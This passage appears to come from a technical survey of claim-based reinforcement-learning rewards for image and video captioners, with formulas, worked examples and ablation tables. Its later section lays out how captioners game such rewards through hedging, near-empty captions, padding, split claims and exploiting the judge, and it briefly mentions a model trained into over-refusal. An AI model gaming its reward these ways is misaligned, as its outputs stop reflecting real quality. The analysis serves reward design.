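In the third row, a true extra detail lowers the reward even though it earns half credit, because that credit of 0.5 is less than the caption's current precision of 0.667. The cap already prevents further extras from raising recall. Below the cap, an extra detail raises recall slightly, but with a weight of 0.7 on precision, this gain rarely makes up for the loss once precision is well above one half.

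For this caption, adding an entity raises the expected reward if it has more than a 42% chance of being right, assuming the reference would mention it if it were really there. The threshold would be 67% with precision alone, while recall alone would reward any guess. But the captioner can't see the reference, so it can't be sure that a true detail will be counted. If references mention only half of the true details of some kind, the threshold for that kind rises to about 64%. If references almost never mention a kind of detail, adding one doesn't raise the expected reward, however sure the captioner is that it's right.

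The cap limits how much recall a captioner can gain by adding many minor details. With half credit for extras and no cap, a caption that matched none of the eight reference entities but named 40 other real ones would have a recall of 20/28 ≈ 0.71. The cap lowers this to 4/12, or one third, the maximum for any caption with no matches. DCScore's recall formula is the same as CuRe's except that it gives full credit for extras and has no cap.

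CuRe computes weighted averages of precision and recall over the categories. Actions and interactions have a weight of 1.8, because Gao and colleagues think that long video captions most often neglect them. Entities and relations have 1.2, attributes and environment 1.0, and the other five categories, including lighting, camera work and written text, 0.8. Because CuRe averages over categories rather than claims, the penalty for an error depends on how many other claims share its category. If a caption has ten entities and one line of written text, getting the text wrong takes 0.8 off the weighted sum for basic precision, while getting one entity wrong takes off only 0.12. CuRe therefore strongly discourages quoting a shop sign when the captioner's reading of it is uncertain, unless the reference quotes it.

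The last part is a length penalty. It starts when a caption has more than 1.5 times as many claims as the reference and grows to a maximum of 0.2 at 2.5 times as many.

### What each term did in training

Gao and colleagues trained the same fine-tuned captioner on several versions of the reward, once each:

| Reward | DREAM-1K precision | DREAM-1K recall | VCapsBench coverage | VCapsBench inconsistency |
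|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 31.37 | 38.75 | 77.51 | 16.81 |
| Basic precision and recall | 42.03 | 35.99 | 78.03 | 16.59 |
| CuRe precision only | 43.09 | 34.59 | 77.76 | 15.08 |
| CuRe recall only | 36.35 | 39.93 | 78.48 | 16.30 |
| Full CuRe | 48.21 | 36.26 | 78.60 | 13.78 |

The full reward gave the best result in every column except DREAM-1K recall, where the captioner scored 2.5 points lower than before training. The holistic reward described earlier lowered recall by only 0.4 points. Splitting captions into claims does not by itself protect coverage. It lets the designer see invented details and missing facts separately, but the result still depends on how the reward weights them, and this reward favored precision.

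Coverage on VCapsBench went up, though. As shares of all questions, right answers rose from 64.5% to 67.8%, wrong answers fell from 13.0% to 10.8%, and unanswerable questions fell from 22.5% to 21.4%. The results on the two benchmarks probably differ because DREAM-1K counts only events, while VCapsBench covers many kinds of detail. A video captioner may be least confident about events, in which case a reward that favors precision would lead it to drop them first, despite their extra weight. The captioner may also have learned which events Gemini tends to mention, while the people who wrote the DREAM-1K descriptions may have chosen others.

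Some of the 17-point gain in DREAM-1K precision could, as with the holistic reward, come from leaving out true but minor events, especially since CuRe discourages details that the reference lacks. The drop in wrong answers on VCapsBench is better evidence that the captions became more truthful.

The recall-only reward was the only one that improved on the starting captioner in all four columns. It still encourages accuracy somewhat, because a claim has to pass the check against the video before it can match anything. It may be the better choice for someone who minds a missing event more than an invented one.

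The full reward produced higher precision than training on precision alone (48.21 against 43.09), for reasons that are less clear. Gao and colleagues suggest that the two terms correct each other's failures. But they mention the length penalty only when defining the full reward, so the runs may differ in more than the recall term, and a penalty on long captions would tend to raise DREAM-1K precision. With one run per version, chance could also explain some of the gap.

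When Gao and colleagues replaced the original captions in three video datasets with captions from CuRe, a small model pretrained on the new captions scored 1.8 to 2.2 points higher on average over six benchmarks.

### The object-level version

A reward that covers only objects needs no judge and takes much less compute. CHAIR can serve as the precision term, but a captioner trained on it alone can learn to name fewer objects, as InstructBLIP did when Nguyen and colleagues trained it this way.

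Their remedy, from August 2026, is the Object Consistency Score, which combines object precision and object coverage the way F1 combines precision and recall. F1 calculated from the average precision and coverage in that experiment fell from 0.72 before the CHAIR-only training to 0.34 after it, so a reward of this form would have penalized the change that CHAIR rewarded.

Like other F1 rewards, the score can encourage guessing. For the starting captioner, naming one more object raises the expected score if that object has more than about a 36% chance of being present. Like CHAIR, the score does not account for colors, numbers or positions.

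### BalCapRL: pointable claims and a language score

BalCapRL rewards three things. GPT-4o-mini judges all of them during training, with reference captions by GPT-5-mini.

- **Precision** is the share of the caption's claims that are both correct and "pointable", meaning that a person could physically point to what the claim describes.
- **Recall** is the share of the reference's claims that the caption states or that a reader could reasonably infer from it. Extra details earn nothing here.
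- **Language quality** is the average of the judge's ratings for clarity, fluency and coherence.

The pointability rule targets sentences such as "the lighting adds depth to the scene". A judge will rarely call such a sentence false, so without the rule a model could safely add them to raise precision. The prompt rejects "happy" and "family" for the same reason. The rule is blunt because a rejected claim stays in the denominator, so calling a smiling child happy lowers precision as much as inventing a bicycle. For evaluation, Ye and colleagues loosened the rule to accept conclusions that visible evidence supports, for instance that a woman in a wedding dress and veil is a bride. CuRe instead gives mood its own category.

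The language score counts only if the caption is between half and twice the length of the reference; otherwise it is zero.

Ye and colleagues removed one part at a time, with equal weights on the remaining terms. The captioner was Qwen2.5-VL-3B:

| Reward | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| All parts | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
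| Without precision | 41.2 | 73.6 | −13.8 | 163 |
| Without recall | 51.8 | 74.9 | −19.3 | 152 |
| Without language quality | 53.4 | 76.3 | −51.0 | 375 |
| Without the pointability rule | 39.2 | 63.5 | −85.7 | 240 |

Without the pointability rule, the captioner filled its captions with commentary. It described a picture of three stone blocks as "serene and contemplative" and praised the balance and harmony of their arrangement. All three scores fell below those of the untrained model. Without the language term, captions grew to almost three times their original length and did best on both measures of content, but they lost many more pairwise comparisons.

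Removing recall had very little effect on DCScore and CaptionQA. The length condition seems to have kept these captions from shrinking. When Ye and colleagues dropped that condition and kept all three terms, the average length fell to 81, well below the untrained model's 131, and DCScore fell to 39.0. An upper limit without a lower one gave almost the same result, with an average length of 80. They suspect that the captioner was writing less to avoid hallucinations. The recall term was meant to prevent this, but the other two terms outweighed it. Precision tends to favor short captions, and so does a language judge whose instructions penalize overloaded sentences and repetition.

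A minimum length is a crude substitute for coverage, since a captioner can meet it with trivial details. But checking length doesn't require a judge, so it avoids judging errors.

The recall term also depends on a good reference, because a captioner trained to match a weak one learns to leave out the facts that the reference is missing. When Ye and colleagues used the dataset's older GPT-4V captions instead of GPT-5-mini's, DCScore fell from 52.0 to 46.8, which is lower than the score with no recall term.

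### CCCaption: questions in place of a reference

A designer can also measure coverage without a reference caption. *CCCaption* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two rewards, one for completeness and one for correctness. For completeness, four vision-language models write multiple-choice questions about each image, and a filter keeps a varied set of about ten. During training, a judge answers five of these from the caption alone, and the reward is the share it gets right. The method resembles CapRL but uses questions from several models, so what one model overlooks matters less. Sampling also shifts away from questions that the judge answers correctly from every rollout or from none, since these create no reward differences within a GRPO group.

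For correctness, a model splits the caption into at most five pieces, and a second judge compares each piece with the image. This addresses the main gap in CapRL, which doesn't penalize invented details that no question covers. But with only five pieces, each piece of a long caption must contain several claims, or some claims go unchecked.

The second judge gives each piece a score from 1 to 5 instead of a verdict. Tang, Wang and colleagues print its prompt in *Supplementary Materials for "CCCaption"*, with five example scores for a picture of a brown dog running on grass. "A black dog running on grass" gets a 2, but "A small brown dog ran freely across the grass" gets a 1. A judge that followed these examples would penalize two harmless embellishments more than a wrong color, and could teach the captioner to write minimal sentences.

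The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-2B on each reward alone and on both. The table gives the share of benchmark questions that a model could answer from the captions, which reflects completeness, and a separate correctness score:

| Reward | Charts: completeness | Charts: correctness | Text in images: completeness | Text in images: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 71.0 | 64.5 | 50.2 | 82.3 |
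| Completeness only | 74.6 | 65.8 | 47.9 | 81.9 |
| Correctness only | 71.6 | 68.1 | 40.5 | 83.6 |
| Both | 75.1 | 66.7 | 55.3 | 83.1 |

On images with text, the correctness reward alone raised correctness by 1.2 points and lowered completeness by almost ten. The threshold argument predicts this trade for a reward that ignores omissions. On charts, however, the same reward did not lower completeness, so the effect depends on the type of image. The completeness reward alone made completeness slightly worse on images with text, which is harder to explain.

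Training on both rewards gave the best completeness on both benchmarks. Over the full set of benchmarks, completeness rose by 2.8 points and correctness by 0.4. The larger gain in completeness is odd because the published formula puts 95% of the weight on correctness. Perhaps most rollouts for an image received similar correctness scores, so their ranking depended mainly on completeness. The printed formula may also have the two weights swapped.

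### RubiCap: pass/fail criteria for each image

RubiCap, which Huang and colleagues propose in place of holistic scores, gives the judge a short list of tests written for each image instead of splitting captions into claims. To write the tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro looks at the image and six captions, one from each of five vision-language models and one from the captioner before training. It treats a detail as true if at least three of the five models agree on it, and writes a pass/fail criterion for each detail that the captioner missed or got wrong. For a picture of a cake, a criterion might require the caption to give the inscription "24 CARROT CAKE".

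Each criterion has a weight of 3 for a critical failure, such as a wrong main subject or a major hallucination, 2 for an important gap, or 1 for polish. The reward is the total weight of the criteria a caption passes, divided by the total weight of all criteria.

This is cheap because the expensive models run only once per image. Descriptions and criteria for 50,000 images cost about $628, or 1.3 cents per image. During training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small text-only model, compares each caption with the criteria.

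The reward can't detect some failures. The judge isn't given the image, so a new invention is penalized only if it conflicts with a criterion. The criteria also cover only what the captioner got wrong at the start. If it already described the three chairs, there is no criterion for them, and it could later stop mentioning them without losing any reward. Because the test is pass/fail, a wrong inscription scores the same as a missing one, so the captioner loses nothing by guessing. Discouraging guesses would require an added penalty for wrong answers.

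The 3-billion-parameter captioner trained with separate terms beat its untrained version in 68.6% of comparisons, compared with 64.0% when trained with the better of the two holistic rewards. For the 7-billion-parameter captioner, the figures were 70.8% and 67.2%. When GPT-5.4 rated captions on separate scales, the larger captioner had the fewest hallucinations of the five sources compared and matched a model ten times its size on completeness. With captions limited to 100 words, it scored 12% higher on CaptionQA than before training, so it had learned to choose more useful facts, not only to write more.

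Huang and colleagues also varied the training setup for the smaller captioner. Their chosen version had win rates between 66.4% and 69.0% across repeated tests, so differences of two or three points may be noise. Severity weights therefore made no clear difference (66.4% with them, 64.0% without). Replacing the small text-only judge with a 72-billion-parameter one that can process images made no clear difference either (68.6% with the small judge, 68.4% with the large one). Using one model instead of five to describe each image had a larger effect, lowering the win rate from 67.6% to 58.2%.

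The small captioner does less well on DCScore, a claim-based measure. When Ye and colleagues tested the released models, the 7-billion-parameter version had gained 4.5 points, but the 3-billion-parameter version scored 43.0, slightly below its starting model's 43.3.

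## From several scores to one training update

Even if a reward scores correctness and coverage separately, the training code can erase the distinction by combining the scores into one advantage per caption. Suppose one caption is accurate but sparse, with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3, and another mentions almost everything but gets most of its claims wrong, with a precision of 0.3 and a recall of 0.9. If the training code adds the two scores, both captions get 1.2, and GRPO reinforces or discourages them equally.

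Ye and colleagues prove a general version of this in the BalCapRL paper. In a group of at least three rollouts, if the scores of all but one caption are held fixed, the remaining caption's advantage depends only on the weighted sum of its scores. This follows because GRPO computes the advantage from the sums alone, subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

### Normalizing each score separately

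Their remedy comes from *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which developed the method for models that call software tools, solve mathematics problems and write code. The training code normalizes each score separately, subtracting the group mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It then multiplies the results by the designer's weights and adds them up. A final normalization over the whole batch keeps the numbers in a stable range.

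Here are three captions of one image, with equal weights and without the batch step:

| Caption | Precision | Recall | Advantage from the sum | Advantage with separate normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.707 | 0.707 − 1.225 = −0.518 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.707 | −1.414 + 1.225 = −0.189 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.6 | +1.414 | 0.707 + 0 = +0.707 |

A and B no longer tie, but B ranks above A only because of caption C. Recall varies slightly less than precision in this group, so dividing each score by its standard deviation gives a difference in recall more weight than an equal difference in precision. If C had a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.9, A would beat B by the same margin.

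Within a group, separate normalization amounts to a weighted sum in which each weight is divided by the spread of its score. The main benefit is that a score can't dominate just because it varies more. In *MO-GRPO*, an earlier paper with the same idea, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) calculate how strongly each score correlates with the advantage. If recall has a standard deviation of 0.20, precision has one of 0.05 and the two are uncorrelated, the advantage from the sum has a correlation of 0.97 with recall and only 0.24 with precision. With separate normalization, both correlations are 0.71.

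Their translation experiment shows that the neglected score can fall. They trained a small Llama model to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under plain GRPO, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model wrote easy English instead of Japanese and got a readability score of 0.99. With separate normalization, both scores rose slightly.

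Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B both ways, with equal weights on precision, recall and language quality:

| Method | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| Plain GRPO on the sum | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |
| Separate normalization | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |

Plain GRPO made the captioner worse on all three benchmarks and shortened its captions by about a quarter, even though the reward included recall. The gap is probably too large to be due to chance, but it comes from one model and one run per method.

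The benefit is smaller in code generation. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trained models of four sizes to write code, using seven rewards. Separate normalization beat plain GRPO by 1.6 points on average for the largest model, but the two methods were within 0.2 points for the other three. Captioning may benefit more because its scores trade off against each other, whereas most of the coding rewards rise together. For example, a program can't pass its tests unless it runs.

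### The weights still set a price

When each score is normalized separately, the trade-off between invented details and missing facts depends on the weights and on how much each score varies within a group. BalCapRL's main run gave precision a weight of 0.1 and recall a weight of 0.3. With these weights, a point of precision is worth a third of a point of recall if both scores vary equally, and a full point if precision varies only a third as much as recall. The trade-off therefore changes from image to image, and a designer who wants to know it has to log the standard deviations as well as the weights.

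The method can also discard useful information about a trade. Suppose three captions have these scores:

| Precision | Recall | Advantage from the sum | Advantage with separate normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.30 | −1.22 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | +1.22 | 0 |

Each step down the table loses 5 points of precision and gains 15 points of recall, a trade many designers would accept. The plain sum favors the last caption. Normalizing the two scores separately and weighting them equally makes them cancel exactly, so the captioner learns nothing from this image. With slightly more weight on precision, training would favor the first caption, however much recall the others gained. Real scores rarely trade off at such a constant rate, but the closer they come to it, the less the size of the trade matters.

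Hu and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps the designer's weighted sum and changes only the number the training code divides it by. This divisor depends on how the scores correlate, not on how much each one varies. Their method outperformed the other two on average at all four model sizes, but they did not test it on captions. It keeps the designer's trade-off between scores fixed within a group, but captions with equal sums still tie.

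### Making one score depend on another

Changing the weights can have little effect when one score is much easier to raise than another. In one of the GDPO experiments, Liu and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for solving mathematics problems and for keeping its answers under 4,000 tokens. The length limit was much easier to learn, and halving its weight barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit. Only cutting the weight to a quarter had a clear effect. Caption training has a similar imbalance, because leaving out a doubtful claim is easier than learning to see the object better.

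Liu and colleagues had more success with a gate, a rule that gives credit for one score only if another meets a condition. When answers had to be correct to earn the length reward, accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. With the gate, changing the weights also had more predictable effects. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) also recommends gating the reward on correctness when a model learns to hack a combination of several scores.

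For captions, a gate on correctness alone could make omission worse, since saying little is the safest way to pass it. BalCapRL uses a gate on length. A caption that is too short or too long loses its language score but keeps its precision and recall scores. Ye and colleagues compared this gate with a penalty that grows steadily as the length leaves the accepted range. The average caption length was 203 with the gate and 90 with the gradual penalty, though DCScore was about the same.

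The upper limit directly affects caption length, which averaged 121 when captions could be no longer than the reference and 313 when they could be three times as long. However, such a gate gives no signal when a whole group fails it. If all eight captions are too short, they all get a language score of zero, so that score doesn't favor the longest, as a gradual penalty would.

### Coverage compared with the starting model

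SARGO, the November 2026 method by Li and colleagues, makes credit for factuality depend on coverage. Its reward considers only objects, using the labels and human captions that come with COCO photographs. Before training, the starting model describes each image once. The share of annotated objects in that description, C₀, becomes the standard for the image. For a new caption with coverage C, the reward uses these quantities:

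- factuality = 1 − 0.7 × (share of named objects that are absent), minus a further 0.3 if any named object is absent
- loss = (C₀ − C) / C₀ if coverage fell, otherwise 0
- gain = (C − C₀) / (1 − C₀) if coverage rose, otherwise 0
- gated factuality = (1 − loss) × factuality
- coverage score = 0.5 − 0.5 × √loss + 0.5 × gain

Let x and y be the amounts by which gated factuality and the coverage score fall short of 1. The reward is 1 − √((x² + y²) / 2), multiplied by a response-quality factor. That factor drops below 1 if the caption has less than 35% as many words as the starting model's caption, or if its wording is more repetitive than that caption's.

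Suppose the café terrace has ten annotated kinds of object and the starting model correctly named six. With a response-quality factor of 1, four possible captions would score as follows:

| Objects named | Gated factuality | Coverage score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 right, none wrong | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 6 right, 1 wrong | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 6 right, none wrong | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
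| 8 right, none wrong | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

The sparse caption has no errors but scores well below the fuller caption, which includes an invented object. Without the coverage gate, the sparse caption would score 0.40 instead of 0.30.

The formula also implies a threshold for guessing. For the caption with six correct objects and no errors, naming a seventh raises the expected reward if it is more than 53% likely to be there. Once the caption contains one false object, the threshold for adding another object drops to about 33%, because the caption has already lost the extra 0.3.

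Li and colleagues removed one part of the reward at a time when training Qwen3-VL-4B. The table gives CHAIR (lower is better) and coverage on AMBER:

| Reward | CHAIR | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 8.0 | 74.2 |
| Full reward | 3.9 | 76.2 |
| Without the response-quality gate | 1.7 | 58.0 |
| Without the coverage term | 4.1 | 62.3 |
| Without the coverage gate | 4.1 | 69.8 |
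| Without the hallucination term | 5.6 | 77.2 |

The version without the response-quality gate had the lowest hallucination rate, but its captions were extremely short. Coverage fell 16 points below the starting model's, even though both coverage mechanisms were still in place. On a second benchmark, Object HalBench, recall fell only from 75.7% before training to 72.7%. That benchmark uses COCO's object categories, as the reward does, which suggests that the captioner learned to name the objects that earned credit and skip most of the others that AMBER counts. The gate prevented this with a crude check on length and repetition that doesn't look at the image.

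Removing either coverage mechanism made captions leave out more and did not make them more accurate. Removing the coverage term did more damage than removing the gate, possibly because the term also rewards finding new objects, while the gate only discourages losing coverage.

Oddly, CHAIR improved from 8.0 to 5.6 without the hallucination term. The same version did not reduce the share of absent objects on Object HalBench, so the effect may be specific to AMBER. It may also come from the other half of SARGO, which changes how training treats individual words.

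### One advantage for the whole caption

GRPO gives every word in a caption the same advantage, even when a judge lists each error, as in *ClaimDiff-RL*. A penalty for an invented bicycle therefore also makes the caption's correct mentions of an awning and chairs less likely.

Most of a penalized response can be free of errors. *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of false tokens in a model's answers to financial questions. It averaged 2.8% per answer, but almost 95% of the groups of eight answers contained at least one answer with a false claim. At that rate, a 300-token answer has about eight false tokens, and a negative advantage lowers the probability of the other 292 as well.

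SARGO addresses this by having the captioner score its own captions again with extra information. For each token in a sampled caption, the training code computes the probability that the captioner assigns to the token given only the image and the instruction, and the probability it assigns when the prompt also includes the image's object labels and human captions. The ratio between the two estimates how well the evidence supports the token.

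Training uses this ratio differently for good and bad captions. In a caption with a positive advantage, well-supported tokens get more of the credit. In one with a negative advantage, the weights are inverted, so poorly supported tokens take more of the blame. The code limits each ratio to between 1/3 and 3 and adjusts it relative to the caption's average. If that average is 1, two words in a café caption might fare like this:

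| Word | Probability without the notes | With the notes | Ratio | Effective advantage in a good caption (+0.8) | In a bad caption (−0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| awning | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.5 | +1.20 | −0.53 |
| bicycle | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.17, limited to 0.33 | +0.27 | −2.40 |

The weights change the size of the update but not its direction. If a good caption invents a bicycle, training still reinforces that detail a little, and if a bad caption correctly mentions an awning, training still punishes that detail somewhat.

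The method applies these weights only if the caption's overall advantage and an advantage based on factuality alone have the same sign. A caption can be more accurate than the other captions for the same image and still score below average because it leaves things out. Penalizing its least supported words more heavily wouldn't correct the omissions, so every token gets the same penalty. When Li and colleagues removed this condition, CHAIR rose from 3.9 to 5.1.

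They also trained the same models with plain GRPO on exactly the same reward. The figures are CHAIR and coverage on AMBER:

| Model | Before training | Plain GRPO | SARGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 8.0 / 74.2 | 7.2 / 71.5 | 3.9 / 76.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.8 / 74.7 | 6.3 / 74.2 | 4.7 / 76.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 6.8 / 68.7 | 6.6 / 69.5 | 5.2 / 70.2 |

On the smaller Qwen model, plain GRPO reduced coverage even though the reward was designed to protect it, while SARGO improved both coverage and CHAIR. SARGO's coverage advantage shrinks to 0.7 points on Gemma, but its CHAIR is lower on all three models.

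SARGO gets more help than plain GRPO because its token weights draw directly on the labels and human captions, which plain GRPO uses only to compute the reward. But that information isn't enough by itself. When Li and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model to imitate its own predictions with the notes, CHAIR was 7.6. Adding this imitation to plain GRPO gave a CHAIR of 9.6, worse than before training. Most photographs don't come with object labels and several human captions, which is a bigger practical limit. A designer could have a strong model write the notes, but its mistakes would influence which words training reinforces.

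*Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) redistributes credit within good responses but keeps the full penalty on every token of a bad one, to suppress all of it. Li and colleagues tried a similar split with their own weights. Targeting only the credit gave a CHAIR of 5.2 and coverage of 77.0. Targeting the penalties as well lowered CHAIR to 3.9 and reduced coverage by less than a point, so the more selective penalty looks worthwhile for captions.

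### Crediting and penalizing individual claims

BALTO, the method from the study of financial answers, goes further by giving true and false words opposite signs. It is designed for text answers based on supplied documents. A model extracts the factual claims from each answer, checks them against the documents and marks the words that make a claim false. If an answer gives the wrong percentage for a fall in revenue, the model marks only the percentage.

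Each false token gets an advantage of −1. The tokens of supported claims evenly split a positive advantage of the same total size, and all other tokens get zero. With 3 false tokens and 60 supported ones, each supported token gets 3/60 = 0.05. An answer without errors gets no update, so training does not reinforce padding answers with safe facts.

On the financial questions, 92.5% of answers from an 8-billion-parameter model trained with BALTO had no false claims, compared with 91.7% under GRPO with a reward for the share of correct claims. BALTO also scored higher for keeping the information in the untrained model's answers, at 57.9 compared with 51.1, but it still lost a lot of that information.

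The results depended on the balance between credit and blame. Without the positive credit, the share of answers free of false claims fell to 78.2% and the information score to 36.1. With a fixed credit of 1 per supported token, information rose to 77.4, but only 49.6% of answers were free of false claims. When the researchers added errors to the labels, missing a fifth of the false tokens lowered that share to 87.5%, while wrongly marking a fifth of the supported tokens as false lowered it to 76.5%. If the same holds for captions, a judge that flags true details as inventions would do more harm than one that overlooks some inventions.

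A caption version of BALTO would still need a separate reward for coverage. If a caption invents a bicycle, training can make the words describing it less likely, but a caption that omits a menu board has no words about the board to adjust. Training can only penalize the whole caption or reinforce the words about the board in another rollout. If none of the eight rollouts mentions the board, there are no such words to reinforce.

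## How claim-level rewards can still be gamed

Training depends on a list of claims and a formula that turns the list into a score, no matter how finely it assigns credit. A captioner can raise that score by changing the wording or number of its claims without describing the image any better.

### Hedging

If the captioner can't tell whether the café awning is red or orange, it can write "a red or orange awning", and the judge may find nothing false. Under the judge's prompt in *ClaimDiff-RL*, such a phrase is an error if the image clearly shows the color, but acceptable if the image is unclear. The captioner still hedged about once every 57 words, so the developers added a penalty that doesn't depend on the judge.

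A program counts hedges in each caption by searching for listed phrases such as "possibly", "appears", "roughly" and "hard to tell", and for alternatives such as "red or orange". It allows one hedge per 90 words, rounded down. If a caption has h hedges beyond that allowance, the program multiplies the caption's reward by e^(−0.1h), which is 0.905 for one extra hedge, 0.819 for two and 0.607 for five. The developers did not tune the 0.1.

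The penalty may be too small to make hedging unprofitable. Take the café caption for which the judge listed eight differences. With the right number of chairs, its actor-only reward would be 0.805. The other options cost this much, if the number of differences stays the same:

| What the caption says about the number of chairs | Loss of reward |
|---|---|
| A wrong number | 0.125 |
| Nothing | 0.098 |
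| A hedge beyond the free allowance, which the judge accepts | 0.077 |
| A hedge within the allowance, which the judge accepts | 0 |

A hedge that gets past the judge loses less reward than an error or an omission, even when the penalty applies. Giving a number scores higher on average than an extra hedge only if the number has at least a 39% chance of being right. The penalty therefore still depends on a judge that catches most hedges.

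In the experiment, the penalty roughly halved the hedging rate. The error counts without the penalty come from the developers' severity-weight experiment, which used the same weights:

| | With the penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges per 100 words | 0.89 | 1.75 |
| Hallucinations per image | 1.52 | 1.60 |
| Missing facts per image | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Errors per caption, minus those in Gemini's caption | 0.68 | 0.52 |

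The captioner ended up with one hedge per 112 words, close to the free allowance. The differences in hallucinations and missing facts could easily be chance. The result in the last row, from 3,000 validation images, got worse. Perhaps some hedges that the judge had accepted became false claims stated firmly, but variation between training runs could also explain the difference.

The same word list sets the penalty and measures the hedging rate, so the lower rate doesn't prove that the captions became less vague. Vague phrases such as "several chairs" and "a reddish awning" aren't on the list. The list may also flag words that aren't being used to hedge. It includes "around", and the paper describes a filter for harmless uses of "or" but not for phrases such as "chairs around a table".

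### Saying almost nothing

*ClaimDiff-RL* gives a neutral reward to captions that leave the judge nothing to compare. This should rarely happen, since the prompt calls for at least one difference and a short caption normally omits something that the reference mentions. The paper doesn't test how much this reward helps. CuRe, the video reward by Gao and colleagues, is stricter because it gives a caption that makes no claims a precision of zero, so pure self-praise also earns nothing.

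A caption can get around both rules by making a single safe claim. In the earlier CuRe example, a caption named 12 entities. Ten were in the video, six matched the reference's eight, and the reward was 0.70. A caption that names just one of the reference's entities has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/8, so its reward is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.125 ≈ 0.74.

A nearly empty caption therefore scores higher than a full one with a few invented and extra details. It doesn't outscore an accurate caption, since one that names only the six matching entities gets 0.925. The captioner trained on CuRe seems to have moved toward accurate captions, since its coverage on VCapsBench rose slightly. A captioner that started with more errors might not. BalCapRL's minimum length guards against nearly empty captions more directly.

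### Padding with true but trivial details

A captioner can also dilute its errors. Suppose it adds eight true but trivial details to the café caption, such as cracks in the pavement, and corrects none of its mistakes. Using the earlier worked example for each reward:

| Reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.750 | 0.850 |
| *ClaimDiff-RL*, actor-only | 0.680 | 0.840 |
| *ClaimDiff-RL*, relative | 0.451 | 0.671 |
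| CuRe, without its length penalty | 0.700 | 0.653 |

The figures for the two *ClaimDiff-RL* rewards assume that the judge lists each detail as a separate difference. The figures for the relative reward also assume that the judge counts each detail as an omission by the reference. Dividing by a fixed number instead of the number of differences would remove this dilution, though the paper doesn't test that.

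CuRe's half credit and cap on extra details make it resistant to padding. Gao and colleagues report that without the cap, the captioner could exploit recall by adding correct but redundant details. They give no figures for a run without the cap, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Commentary that nobody can point to

Remarks about harmony or atmosphere are a safer kind of padding, because a judge will seldom call them false. BalCapRL's pointability rule reduced such commentary but did not eliminate it. In Ye and colleagues' example, the captioner trained with the rule describes the shape, position and wear of three stone blocks, but still ends by praising their "natural beauty and historical significance". They also acknowledge that the rule can undervalue reasonable conclusions that nobody can point to, which earn credit only if the reference caption contains them.

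*ClaimDiff-RL* has no equivalent rule. Its judge can mark a subjective remark as a level 1 error, which carries the smallest penalty. If the judge accepts the remark as supported, it counts as another harmless difference and dilutes the effect of the real errors.

### Repetition and split claims

Repeating a correct claim raises ordinary precision if the reward counts the claim twice. The café caption has 9 correct claims out of 12, so mentioning the awning again would raise its precision from 0.75 to 10/13 ≈ 0.77. *ClaimDiff-RL* states that its judge prompt treats repetition as an error, but the prompt printed in its appendix has no such rule.

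In CuRe, a repeated claim can't match the same reference claim again, so it earns only half credit, as an extra detail does. In the 12-entity example, repeating a matched entity lowers the reward from 0.700 to 0.691. BalCapRL relies on its language score to discourage repetition. Without that score, the captioner wrote much longer captions, which Ye and colleagues suspect were filled with repetition and long lists.

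Splitting one fact into several claims is harder to detect than repeating a sentence exactly. "The awning is above the chairs" and "the chairs are below the awning" state the same fact, but a model that splits captions into claims may count two. The captioner can also combine doubtful details into one phrase, so that "a bicycle with a basket and a bell" might count as one false claim instead of three.

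Suppose the café caption words three of its nine true claims so that each counts twice, and combines its three false claims so that they count as one. Its precision rises from 9/12 = 0.75 to 12/13 ≈ 0.92, although it describes the same scene with the same errors. Matching each claim once limits how much this can raise recall, but it doesn't fully protect precision. Neither CuRe nor BalCapRL reports a test of this shortcut. A designer could merge claims that follow from each other before counting, and instruct the splitting model to treat a list of attributes the same way whether it is in one sentence or three.

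### Exploiting the judge

Even a perfect reward formula would depend on the judge's verdicts. If the judge tends to accept confident descriptions of tiny background lettering, GRPO will reinforce them even when they are wrong. *ClaimDiff-RL* warns that a captioner may learn to exploit the judge's preferences or the style of its prompt. Ye and colleagues found that BalCapRL still worked when they trained with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini or GPT-5.4 as the judge. This is reassuring, but OpenAI makes all three models, so they may make the same mistakes.

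The over-refusing model described earlier comes from a July 2026 study in which Yao and colleagues tested what makes such exploitation worse. They trained Qwen3-VL models of four sizes to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones, and compared three main rewards:

- The outcome-only reward checks whether the model answered or refused. Refusing a dangerous question scores 6 points more than answering it, and answering a harmless one scores 3 points more than refusing.
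- The answer-aware reward uses smaller differences and adds credit for words that also appear in a reference answer.
- The evidence-aware reward adds credit for naming things on a list of the image's contents. It also penalizes content words that appear in neither the list nor the reference answer.

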